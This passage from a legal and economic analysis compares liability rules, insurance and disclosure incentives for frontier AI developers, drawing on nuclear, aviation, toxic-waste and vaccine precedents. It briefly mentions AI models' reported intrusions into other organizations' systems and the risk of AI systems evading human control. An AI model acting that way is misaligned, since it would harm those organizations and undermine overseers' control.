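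Supporters of compulsory insurance also hope that insurers will be more cautious than developers about which projects go ahead. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous capabilities, so a developer could proceed only after persuading an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A premium due now may influence their managers more than a disaster they don't expect.

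### What insurers cover now

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms used across the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

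The insurer Berkley went further, writing an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. The exclusion applies to claims arising from almost any use or development of AI.

In July 2026, an executive who had helped write the standard AI exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked their coverage. Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it, and Jones Day notes that cyber or property insurance may pay for some business interruptions. A few insurers sell AI-specific policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions one from Munich Re and one from the startup Armilla, in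 partnership with Lloyd's.

These changes mainly affect businesses that use AI. For developers, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering. In it, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and discloses that its own insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also discloses that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

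A law that required $200 billion of coverage might amount to a ban, because nobody would sell the policy. Some supporters would accept a ban on the most dangerous models, but a legislature that wants one should say so. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) instead proposes government measures to build up an AI insurance market.

### The nuclear model

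Congress dealt with a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because an accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant owners to carry insurance and capped the industry's liability. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), owners must now carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

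$500 million + (95 reactors × $158 million) = about $15.5 billion

A 5 percent surcharge on the reactor payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further relief. Congress most recently extended the act through the end of 2065.

In the most serious accidents, operators must give up their main legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so in practice nearly all claims go to a single source of money.

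Trout proposes a version for frontier AI in which developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. No one else would be liable for the harm, insurance would be compulsory, and the law would cap the developer's liability. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above its assets, with insurance up to that cap, would improve on the current situation. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. He suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce the amount of AI development rather than make it safer.

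The size of the cap can determine which safety regime a developer chooses. If Ramakrishnan's firm carried insurance only up to the nuclear limit of $16.3 billion, at premiums that fully reflected its safety measures, its total costs would be $173 million with the $10 million regime, $131.5 million with the $50 million regime and $216.3 million with the $200 million regime. It would therefore choose the $50 million regime. If its coverage and the cap were both $200 billion, it would choose the safest regime.

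Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Past accidents offer too little data for pricing a rare catastrophe, so insurers would have to study its causes and inspect developers. They would also have to pool their money, and insurers in a single pool can pay for safety research without worrying that rivals will use it for free. The pool that insures American nuclear plants already sends engineers to inspect them. A separate body run by the nuclear industry once warned a utility and was ignored, then got the utility's top executives removed by sharing the warnings with its board and the federal regulator.

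Trout calls the nuclear scheme successful, but no accident has tested its upper layer. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of what the first layer then provided. They also advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. That counts in the scheme's favor, but it is little evidence of how the scheme would handle a much larger disaster.

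The main objection to a cap is that victims bear any loss above it. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, nearly eight times the nuclear limit. AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to split $200 billion equally, each would owe about $33 billion.

### Sharing the loss across the industry

Friedman would have other developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. He expects companies to watch one another more closely if they might have to pay for a rival's disaster, and to share safety tools that they now have little reason to give away. To stop developers from relying on their rivals' money, he would normally require the responsible developer to use up its own first.

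The proposal increases the money available to victims, but Weil observes that joint liability raises the largest payable sum by less than a factor of ten, which is not enough for the worst cases. Developers may also find it hard to judge the safety of rivals that guard their methods closely, and a careful company could have to pay for harm it could not have prevented.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault compensation schemes, which would pay people injured by AI agents without proof of fault. These schemes could pay much faster than a lawsuit, but they would give developers little reason to invest in safety unless riskier companies had to contribute more.

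Nobody could collect money under any of these arrangements after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, the insurers and the developers. Weil's punitive damages would be due before the catastrophe if a smaller accident came first. Insurers also collect premiums in advance, but they have no reason to charge for a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim. Even if insurance were compulsory, the premium would leave out the risk of human extinction.

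When a harm could be larger than a developer can pay for, the law has to act on developers before it occurs. Shavell notes that direct safety regulation can do this without relying on a company's assets, but how well it works is limited by how well the regulator understands the danger. Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

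## How does each standard change what developers investigate and disclose?

Regulators, insurers and courts learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Lawsuits can force a developer to hand over private documents, but the prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage it from running the tests that would produce such documents.

### What lawsuits bring to light

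In the 1990s, when several countries were considering changes to medical malpractice law, some doctors' organizations asked for strict liability in place of negligence, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira (2022) explain in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that insurers usually pay the damages in malpractice cases, but no insurance covers a lost reputation. In a negligence suit, the patient's lawyers ask what the doctor knew, whether the injury was avoidable and how the doctor's work compared with that of colleagues. Under strict liability, they mainly have to show that the treatment caused the injury, so future patients learn much less about the doctor.

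A claimant who must prove carelessness has a reason to demand a company's test results and internal messages, and to question its safety staff under oath. Customers, employees and regulators can use whatever becomes public, even if the case later settles. Jacob and Shapira give the example of the *Chicago Tribune*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for reporting on dangerous baby products. Its reporters drew on depositions and documents from lawsuits that the manufacturers had settled.

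*Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) argues that negligence rulings can also spread awareness of newly discovered risks by specifying what care requires. If a court held that a developer should have cut off internet access before a hacking test, other developers would learn of both the danger and the precaution.

The contrast between negligence and strict liability is smaller in practice than in theory. *Benavides* was a products liability case, but arguments over Autopilot's design still revealed a great deal about Tesla's choices. Claimants who want punitive damages also look for evidence of what managers knew, whichever rule governs compensation. Negligence therefore has its clearest advantage over a full strict liability rule that does not allow punitive damages.

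Fluet and Mungan (2025), in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, find that a fault-based rule informs outsiders better only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough. Otherwise it adds noise. The public might learn little from a verdict on whether a developer chose the right tests, since experts disagree about which tests matter. The internal documents could still be valuable to people able to judge them.

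Confidential settlements can keep those documents private. Jacob and Shapira cite an Israeli study in which malpractice defendants paid more to settle than courts awarded in matching cases, and think the defendants paid the extra to avoid bad publicity. They suggest that after, say, a fifth complaint about the same defect, courts should release basic details of the earlier ones. Private arbitration worries them more because it may leave no public record for journalists to search for patterns.

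### Whether to run a costly test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 20 percent chance of being able to help criminals shut down hospital computers. A $2 million test would show whether the model has this ability. If it does, releasing it unchanged would cause $50 million of expected harm, and a $10 million safeguard would reduce that to $5 million. If it doesn't, the model will do no harm.

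Without the test, the safeguard is not worth buying. It costs $10 million and prevents, on average, only 20 percent of $45 million, or $9 million. The expected harm from releasing the untested model is $10 million. With the test, the developer can buy the safeguard only if the model needs it, and the total cost to society is

2 + 0.2 × (10 + 5) = $5 million

The table shows what the developer itself expects to pay. It assumes that a developer found negligent pays for all the harm.

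| Rule | Without the test | With the test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, if the court considers only known dangers | Nothing | $4 million | No |
| Negligence, if the court treats the missing test as a breach | $10 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, if a bad result also costs $30 million in lost sales | $10 million | $11 million | No |

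Under strict liability, learning of a bad result saves the developer money, because it can then expect to pay $15 million for the safeguard and the remaining harm instead of $50 million.

Under negligence, the same result can leave a developer worse off than if it had not tested. If courts consider only the dangers a developer knew about, releasing the untested model is reasonable and costs the developer nothing. After a bad result, the developer must spend $10 million on the safeguard or face liability for $50 million of expected harm.

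The incentive reverses if a court would treat the failure to test as careless. A developer unsure how the court would rule should test if it thinks the chance of that ruling is above 40 percent, because 40 percent of $10 million equals the $4 million cost of testing and acting on the result.

Economists have reached similar general conclusions. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's 1992 finding that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about their risks, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Louis Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can encourage too much investigation. In the example, a developer that expects a court to find it negligent for skipping a test would pay up to $8 million for that test, though it is worth only $7 million to society, because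 a developer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the remaining harm.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate under either rule. A company that dislikes uncertainty may prefer to buy insurance at a price based on the average risk, even if information about its own risk is free, because it might learn that its risk is much higher.

### When knowledge is still costly under strict liability

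Punitive damages can again penalize a developer for knowing about a danger. A test result in the developer's files may show that it knew, and a jury may punish it for going ahead. In the example, punitive awards alone would stop a strictly liable developer from testing only if they averaged more than five times the compensation. Awards that large are unlikely against a company that found a danger and bought the safeguard. They are a bigger risk if no good safeguard exists and the company wants to release the model anyway. A manager who expects to be in that position has a reason not to order the test.

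Bad publicity can also discourage testing. If a bad result would cost the developer more than $25 million in lost sales, the developer will not test, even under strict liability. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring companies to publish their results can reduce testing too. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers will be suspicious of its silence, but they cannot tell whether it found a problem or never looked. When disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests must publish bad results as well, so testing is riskier and fewer companies do it. Either rule can be better for society, depending on the circumstances.

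Polinsky and Shavell reach essentially the same conclusion under negligence, because customers bear the harm that careful companies still cause. In their model, the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, because customers expect full compensation and so do not care how risky the product is. That finding is less reassuring for frontier AI, where compensation may be incomplete and a bad result may also alarm investors and regulators.

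### Does liability discourage the research that matters most?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but thinks that relying on liability alone is in some respects perverse for frontier AI. Developers have most of the expertise, and some of the worst risks, such as AI systems evading human control, are still poorly understood. He thinks learning more about these risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI. He is therefore disturbed that tort law, which he calls the only existing institution that governs AI development in any general way, gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose them. Market pressure already discourages both, and lawsuits make this worse.

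He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages so that companies are not penalized for knowing about a risk, but compensatory damages alone may not make companies careful enough. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because the claimant no longer has to prove anything about the developer's conduct.

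Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in an attack. If it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Suppose the hosted model would cause $10 million of expected harm, 90 percent of it traceable, while publication would cause $20 million, 20 percent of it traceable. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $9 million if it hosts the model and $4 million if it publishes the weights, so it has a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it would expect to pay nothing if it hosted the model carefully, and $4 million if it published the weights and a court found that careless.

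The best reply to his wider argument is that ignorance is often a poor defense. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that claimants can use a company's safety reports to prove what it knew, but that products liability law also treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, as in *Borel*. A developer that refuses to test may therefore lose anyway, and have no results to show that it was careful. Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that good records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said that documented governance could do this. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI adds that liability draws on private companies' expertise without requiring society to agree first on how large the risks are.

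This reply works well for known dangers. A court would probably find a developer careless if it skipped a test for biological weapons capability that all its competitors ran, so the chance of liability would be well above the 40 percent in the example. The reply is weaker for dangers that nobody has yet learned to test for, because a court is unlikely to call a company careless for not inventing a test. Ramakrishnan is most worried about research into such tests, and his objection still holds for that research.

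He suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to look for or disclose a harmful incident, or to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. But these penalties would apply only after a claimant had won a tort suit. In the second row of the table, the developer avoids liability because it did not know of the danger, so the extra damages would never apply. They would work better under strict liability. In the last row, a 20 percent surcharge on an untested developer's damages would raise its expected cost to $12 million, so it would run the test.

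*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) suggests that a developer that keeps its practices secret should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its training and inference practices with a public authority would instead be judged by a recognized standard. This would reward openness, but developers that did not register would also have to pay for some reported harms because they were almost impossible to disprove.

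### Legal protection for companies that investigate

Several existing rules are meant to keep companies from being penalized for learning about a problem. The federal rule against using later safety improvements to prove negligence also bars using them to prove a product defect. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict products liability. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to delay a repair, and risk more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one claimant. The families suing OpenAI in California's courts could therefore use later changes to ChatGPT to support their strict liability claims but not to prove negligence. Many federal courts also admit a company's report on what went wrong, even when they exclude evidence of the repair that followed.

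Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, but the Supreme Court said in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts. A developer therefore cannot hide a routine safety test by sending the results to its lawyers. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from a security firm. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

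Even where privilege works, it can keep useful findings from people who could act on them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability. Companies then hide investigation results to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as has happened in cyber insurance. The paper recommends a government database where developers could report incidents voluntarily and anonymously.

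Aviation has such a system. Pilots can report their mistakes to a program run by NASA, which removes identifying details, and regulators generally do not punish those who promptly report unintentional violations. A separate statute keeps the federal accident board's conclusions out of damages suits, though claimants can use its investigators' factual findings. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in frontier AI because there are so few developers that the details of an incident might reveal which one was involved.

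Whistleblower protection helps outsiders learn about test results that a company would rather hide. California's SB 53, for example, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers. But such laws could also give a cynical manager another reason not to order a test that might reveal a danger.

Required testing deals with the problem most directly, because the developer no longer chooses whether to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but regulators do not know enough to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A fixed list of tests for frontier AI could soon be out of date. Ramakrishnan would therefore legally require developers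 to investigate their risks, and give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so properly.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter developers from skipping tests. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, caps financial penalties at $1 million. That is less than the $4 million the developer in the example saves by not testing.

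### What companies have published since 2025

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Liability gives companies a reason to publish good results. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing and cited its public safety scorecard as proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their models' intrusions before the lawsuits over them began, and Anthropic then searched its own records for more. This suggests that fear of liability does not always keep developers quiet. But the organizations whose systems the models entered might have revealed the intrusions anyway, and California already required developers to report critical safety incidents. The disclosures also had legal consequences, since California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on what the state describes as the company's own admissions.

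None of these events isolates the effect of legal risk, because nobody outside the companies knows which tests they decided not to run or which results they kept private. The first suits over the intrusions were filed only in September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the suits will lead developers to publish less.

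## What do experiments and the record of other industries show?

In theory, negligence and strict liability lead a firm that can pay its debts to take the same care, and differ mainly in how much risky activity they allow. The theory is hard to test because outsiders rarely see what a company spends on care. Researchers have therefore paid students to play injurers in laboratory experiments, or counted accidents, patents and new products in industries where the law changed.

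Only a few of these studies compare negligence with strict liability. Most compare more liability with less, for example by looking at an industry before and after Congress limited lawsuits. A fall in lawsuits could have the same effect under either rule, yet people often cite such studies in arguments over which rule is better.

### Laboratory comparisons of the two rules

The earliest experiment, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), favored negligence. Participants chose repeatedly from a wide range of care levels and lost money if they caused an accident, but there was no real victim. According to *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), participants under negligence met the standard of care when it was at or near the efficient level, and their choices stayed steady over 35 rounds. Under strict liability,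 they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

Participants in the experiment knew exactly how much care was enough under negligence, but had to work out the best amount under strict liability. A frontier developer may have to work it out under either rule, because courts have not yet settled what reasonable care requires of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for negligence with a clear standard, such as one a statute might set, than for negligence as courts now apply it to AI.

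Angelova and colleagues found no significant difference between the liability rules in their experiment. They recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany, 180 of whom earned a place in the main part by solving arithmetic problems. A player acting as the firm had 40 units of money, worth about 6.70 euros. Each round carried a 5 percent chance of an accident, which the player could cut to 1 percent by paying 1 unit. An accident wiped out another student's money, which was 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. Under negligence, a player who had bought the precaution in that round owed nothing.

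With a harm of 30 units, the precaution saves a strictly liable player 4 percent of 30, or 1.2 units, which is more than it costs. Under negligence it saves 5 percent of 30, or 1.5 units, because a careful player is not liable. Without liability it saves the player nothing. A player who cared only about money would therefore always buy the precaution under either rule and never buy it without liability.

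| Rule | How often theory predicts the precaution | How often players bought it, harm of 30 | How often players bought it, harm of 50 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% | 70% |

The gap between strict liability and negligence is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between either rule and no liability is not. Players bought the precaution half the time even when they gained nothing from it. Liability mainly changed the behavior of students who described themselves as selfish. If companies are similar, liability matters most for developers whose managers care least about safety.

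The experiment is a weak test of the judgment-proof problem, even though no player could pay for the larger harm in full. In the paper's model, a strictly liable player should buy the precaution if they have at least 25 units to lose (1 ÷ 0.04), and a player under negligence if they have at least 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). The two rules should therefore lead to different choices only for players with between 20 and 25 units. Every player had at least 35, which was enough to make the precaution worth buying under either rule. A small developer facing a catastrophe many times larger than its assets may not have enough at stake to be careful.

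A later experiment favors strict liability. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet let participants choose actions that earned them money but could impose losses on strangers. They compared no liability, strict liability, and a negligence rule under which players paid only if an action did more harm than good. Even in versions where enforcement was too weak to make harmful actions unprofitable, both liability rules made participants more considerate, and the effect seemed greater under strict liability. *Law and Norms*, a later version of the paper, explains that people weigh their own gain against losses that nobody will compensate, and that a liability rule makes them give more weight to efficiency even when it does not deter them financially.

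One experiment thus favors negligence, one finds no difference and one favors strict liability. Their designs differ in too many ways to tell what caused the different results. Kornhauser and Schotter, for instance, let players choose among many levels of care, while Angelova and colleagues offered a single precaution, so players could not be slightly too careful or slightly too careless.

How much care people take may also depend on who receives the money. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach 2020) reports an experiment with 308 participants in Bonn, half of them injurers and half victims. An injurer could spend up to 240 points to reduce the chance of an accident from 100 percent to 20 percent. An accident cost the victim 300 points. Depending on the rule being tested, the injurer then paid 270 points to the victim as damages, paid the same sum to a charity as a fine,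 or paid nothing. Standard theory predicts the same care under damages and fines, but participants spent about 25 percent more on care when the money went to the victim than when it went to the charity. The experiment did not include a negligence rule, but it suggests that a civil penalty and an equally large damages award may have different effects, at least on individuals.

These participants were mostly students playing for small sums, without a company's shareholders, lawyers and competitors. They also knew the odds, whereas a frontier developer does not know the probability of a catastrophe. In Angelova and colleagues' experiment, the computer recorded whether each player had bought the precaution, which ruled out court error. Players also could not abandon the risky activity, and Angelova and colleagues recommend a further experiment in which players could change how much of it they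 do. Their finding of no difference therefore comes from conditions in which none would be expected in theory. The main theoretical arguments for strict liability, that it discourages excessive activity and rewards precautions a court would overlook, remain largely untested in the laboratory.

### Toxic waste and workplace accidents

Hazardous waste law allows a direct comparison of the two rules outside the laboratory. The federal Superfund law of 1980 made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the most contaminated sites. States passed their own laws for other sites, and only some required proof of negligence. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987, and forty had it by 1995.

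In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) counted reported spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and industrial solvents in every state from 1987 to 1995. After allowing for the amount of manufacturing and the numbers of large and small plants, they generally found 30 to 70 percent more spills in states with strict liability than in states with negligence rules.

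Much of the difference came from small plants. A state with average numbers of large and small plants could expect about 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, which is not a statistically reliable difference. But the strict liability states had more plants, and small plants caused a disproportionate share of the spills there. This fits the theory that firms with few assets have little to fear from strict liability. For solvents, the effect of strict liability disappeared once the study accounted for the kinds of industry in each state.

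States might also have adopted strict liability because they already had a bad record. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested this with data on injuries from spills. A simple comparison again made strict liability look worse, with more than twice as many injuries in states that had it. But states with many past spills and injuries were more likely to have chosen strict liability, and when Alberini and Austin modeled that choice, the result reversed. They estimated about half as many injuries under strict liability as in a comparable negligence state. Among states with strict liability, injuries fell by roughly 10 percent over the first five years. The published version (2002) concludes that strict liability makes spills less frequent and less severe, although small firms are still associated with more spills in those states.

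The later result is more credible because it takes account of why states chose their laws. But it is not very secure, since the estimate went from twice as many injuries to half as many when the method changed. The contrast between the states was also incomplete, because companies in negligence states still faced strict liability under federal law for the worst sites. The researchers had no figures for what companies spent on care, so they inferred it from accidents.

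American states made a similar change in the early twentieth century when they introduced workers' compensation, which pays injured workers whether or not anyone was at fault. Before then, workers generally had to prove that their employer was negligent. James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after the change, but Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose.

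The difference is probably because factory owners could put guards on machines and supervise their workers, while miners worked in scattered underground rooms where their own choices mattered more. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is more like the factory owner. One that has published the model's weights has less control than the mine owner did. Workers' compensation is also only roughly equivalent to strict liability, because it limits what an employer pays for each injury.

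### Moving dangerous work to smaller firms

Companies can respond to liability without making anything safer. In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees, to make it. Alberini and Austin report that Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant and that emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences Products $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid. A court did fine Allied for its own pollution of the James River.

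Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behavior across the American economy. They studied diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a dangerous substance, by which time a small company may no longer exist. Using data from 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. They interpreted this as a sign that large firms were separating dangerous work from their own assets.

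They studied an increase in liability rather than comparing the two rules, and they inferred the motive from the pattern of new companies. The hazardous waste data only partly support their conclusion. Small firms had more spills under strict liability, but between 1987 and 1995, when many states were adopting that rule, small firms' share of all manufacturing plants rose only from 67 to 70 percent.

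Other companies grew instead. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) studied businesses whose workers had handled chemicals that scientists later found to cause cancer. Those businesses, especially the financially weak ones, tended to respond by buying large, unrelated companies with strong cash flows. This may have left more money for victims, but it did nothing to protect workers.

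Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a developer would find it harder to repeat Allied's arrangement for all of its work. It could more easily hand dangerous testing, or the sale of a risky product, to a contractor with little money.

### Small aircraft and the care that users take

By the early 1990s, manufacturers of small planes faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades before. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this law to study moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost.

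The age limit allowed an unusually clean test. When a plane turned 18, its owner and pilot lost the right to sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer had designed and built the plane long before and could do little to change it. Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 planes, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to represent the whole fleet from 1982 to 2003. This let them compare planes under and over the age limit, before and after the law.

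Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent. Owners retired some older planes, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Accidents without mechanical failure, which pilots can do more to prevent, fell notably.

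The study is good evidence that compensation can make users less careful. It supports the argument that a hospital would keep better backups if it could not expect a developer to pay for lost records. It does not show how liability affects manufacturers, because it was designed to hold their care constant. Pilots also risk their own lives and are trained to avoid accidents, so the finding may not extend to chatbot users or bystanders.

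Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way liability might have made flying more dangerous. They report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and they blame this increase for a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes. People kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

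Despite its title, the study compares higher liability costs with lower ones and does not show that a negligence standard would have worked better. Recession and high interest rates probably also reduced sales. A similar problem could arise with AI if fear of lawsuits delayed a safer model and customers kept using an older one. But a developer that hosts its own models can withdraw the old one, while Cessna could not recall every plane it had sold since 1927.

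### Research and new products

Moderate liability seems to encourage research, while very high liability discourages it. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs with research spending and new products at American manufacturing firms. At the average level in the sample, liability costs raised research spending, relative to the size of the business, by 15 percent. A firm that would otherwise have spent 4 percent of its sales on research would spend 4.6 percent. At very high levels, the effect became negative.

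The increase was greater for product research than for research into manufacturing processes. This would fit with companies redesigning products to avoid lawsuits over defective designs, but the study did not measure how much of the research concerned safety. Inventive industries may also attract more lawsuits because their products are new, which would make it harder to tell cause from effect.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* is more pessimistic about the American system. It accepts that liability sometimes leads to new safety measures, but argues that excessive and unpredictable awards generally prevent this, and that the effect is worst for new products with uncertain risks. Frontier models fit that description. However, excessive and unpredictable awards would be a problem under negligence too.

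Medical implants show how liability can affect a whole supply chain. DuPont supplied Teflon to Vitek, a small company that used it in jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which later stopped supplying material for permanent implants. Makers of silicone breast implants and their suppliers faced mass litigation at about the same time.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared trends in implant technology with trends in technologies unaffected by this rise in suppliers' legal risk. They found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant change in the suppliers' own patenting of polymers. Implants were a small market for chemical companies, so they could leave it and continue their other research.

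A frontier developer could make the same choice. If it earned little from a startup that used its model for medical advice but could be liable for the startup's mistakes, it might prohibit medical uses. That would be a loss if the startup's product was useful and a gain if it was dangerous, but counting innovations would not show which.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) combined records of lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over a type of device, both the sued companies and others selling such devices introduced fewer new products of that type. Galasso and Luo found no such decline for other types of device and no slowdown in patenting. Companies apparently became more cautious about what they sold without reducing their inventive work.

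An AI developer might likewise continue its research while releasing fewer models or features. That could reduce the risks from chatbots but might do little to prevent accidents inside the developer's own laboratories. The device study also concerns lawsuits in general and does not show whether companies would have held back fewer products under a negligence rule.

### Vaccine makers and the 1986 act

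The best-known case of liability driving companies out of a market concerns a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP. Parents who believed the vaccine had caused brain damage sued its makers, though most later research did not support the link. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), claimants filed only nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984 the country ran short of vaccine.

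Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. Claimants must seek compensation from the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the act also bars claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design, if the vaccine was properly made and came with adequate warnings.

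Supply recovered, and companies kept developing vaccines. Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three federal policies, including the 1986 act, that made particular vaccines more profitable. Together, the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases they targeted. Because her estimate combines the act with two policies that increased demand, it does not isolate the effect of reduced liability.

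Safety improvements did not stop either. In the 1990s American doctors replaced the old whooping cough component with a purified one that caused fewer side effects. The earlier lawsuits, regulators, public concern and Japan's experience with a purified vaccine since 1981 may each have contributed to that change. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, objected that without design claims nobody would ensure that manufacturers kept improving their vaccines as science advanced.

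The episode supports Ramakrishnan's point that liability can remove products that do far more good than harm. It gives weaker support for preferring negligence to strict liability, because Congress replaced most lawsuits with a compensation fund instead of choosing between the two rules. Vaccine makers also had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a vaccine. A law that protected AI developers from lawsuits without creating a similar regulator or fund would copy only the part of the arrangement that benefits companies.

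### How AI companies have responded

None of the studies described above concerns frontier AI developers, and none measures what a company spent on safety. The closest observations are changes companies made after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. In October 2025, while several families were suing it, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

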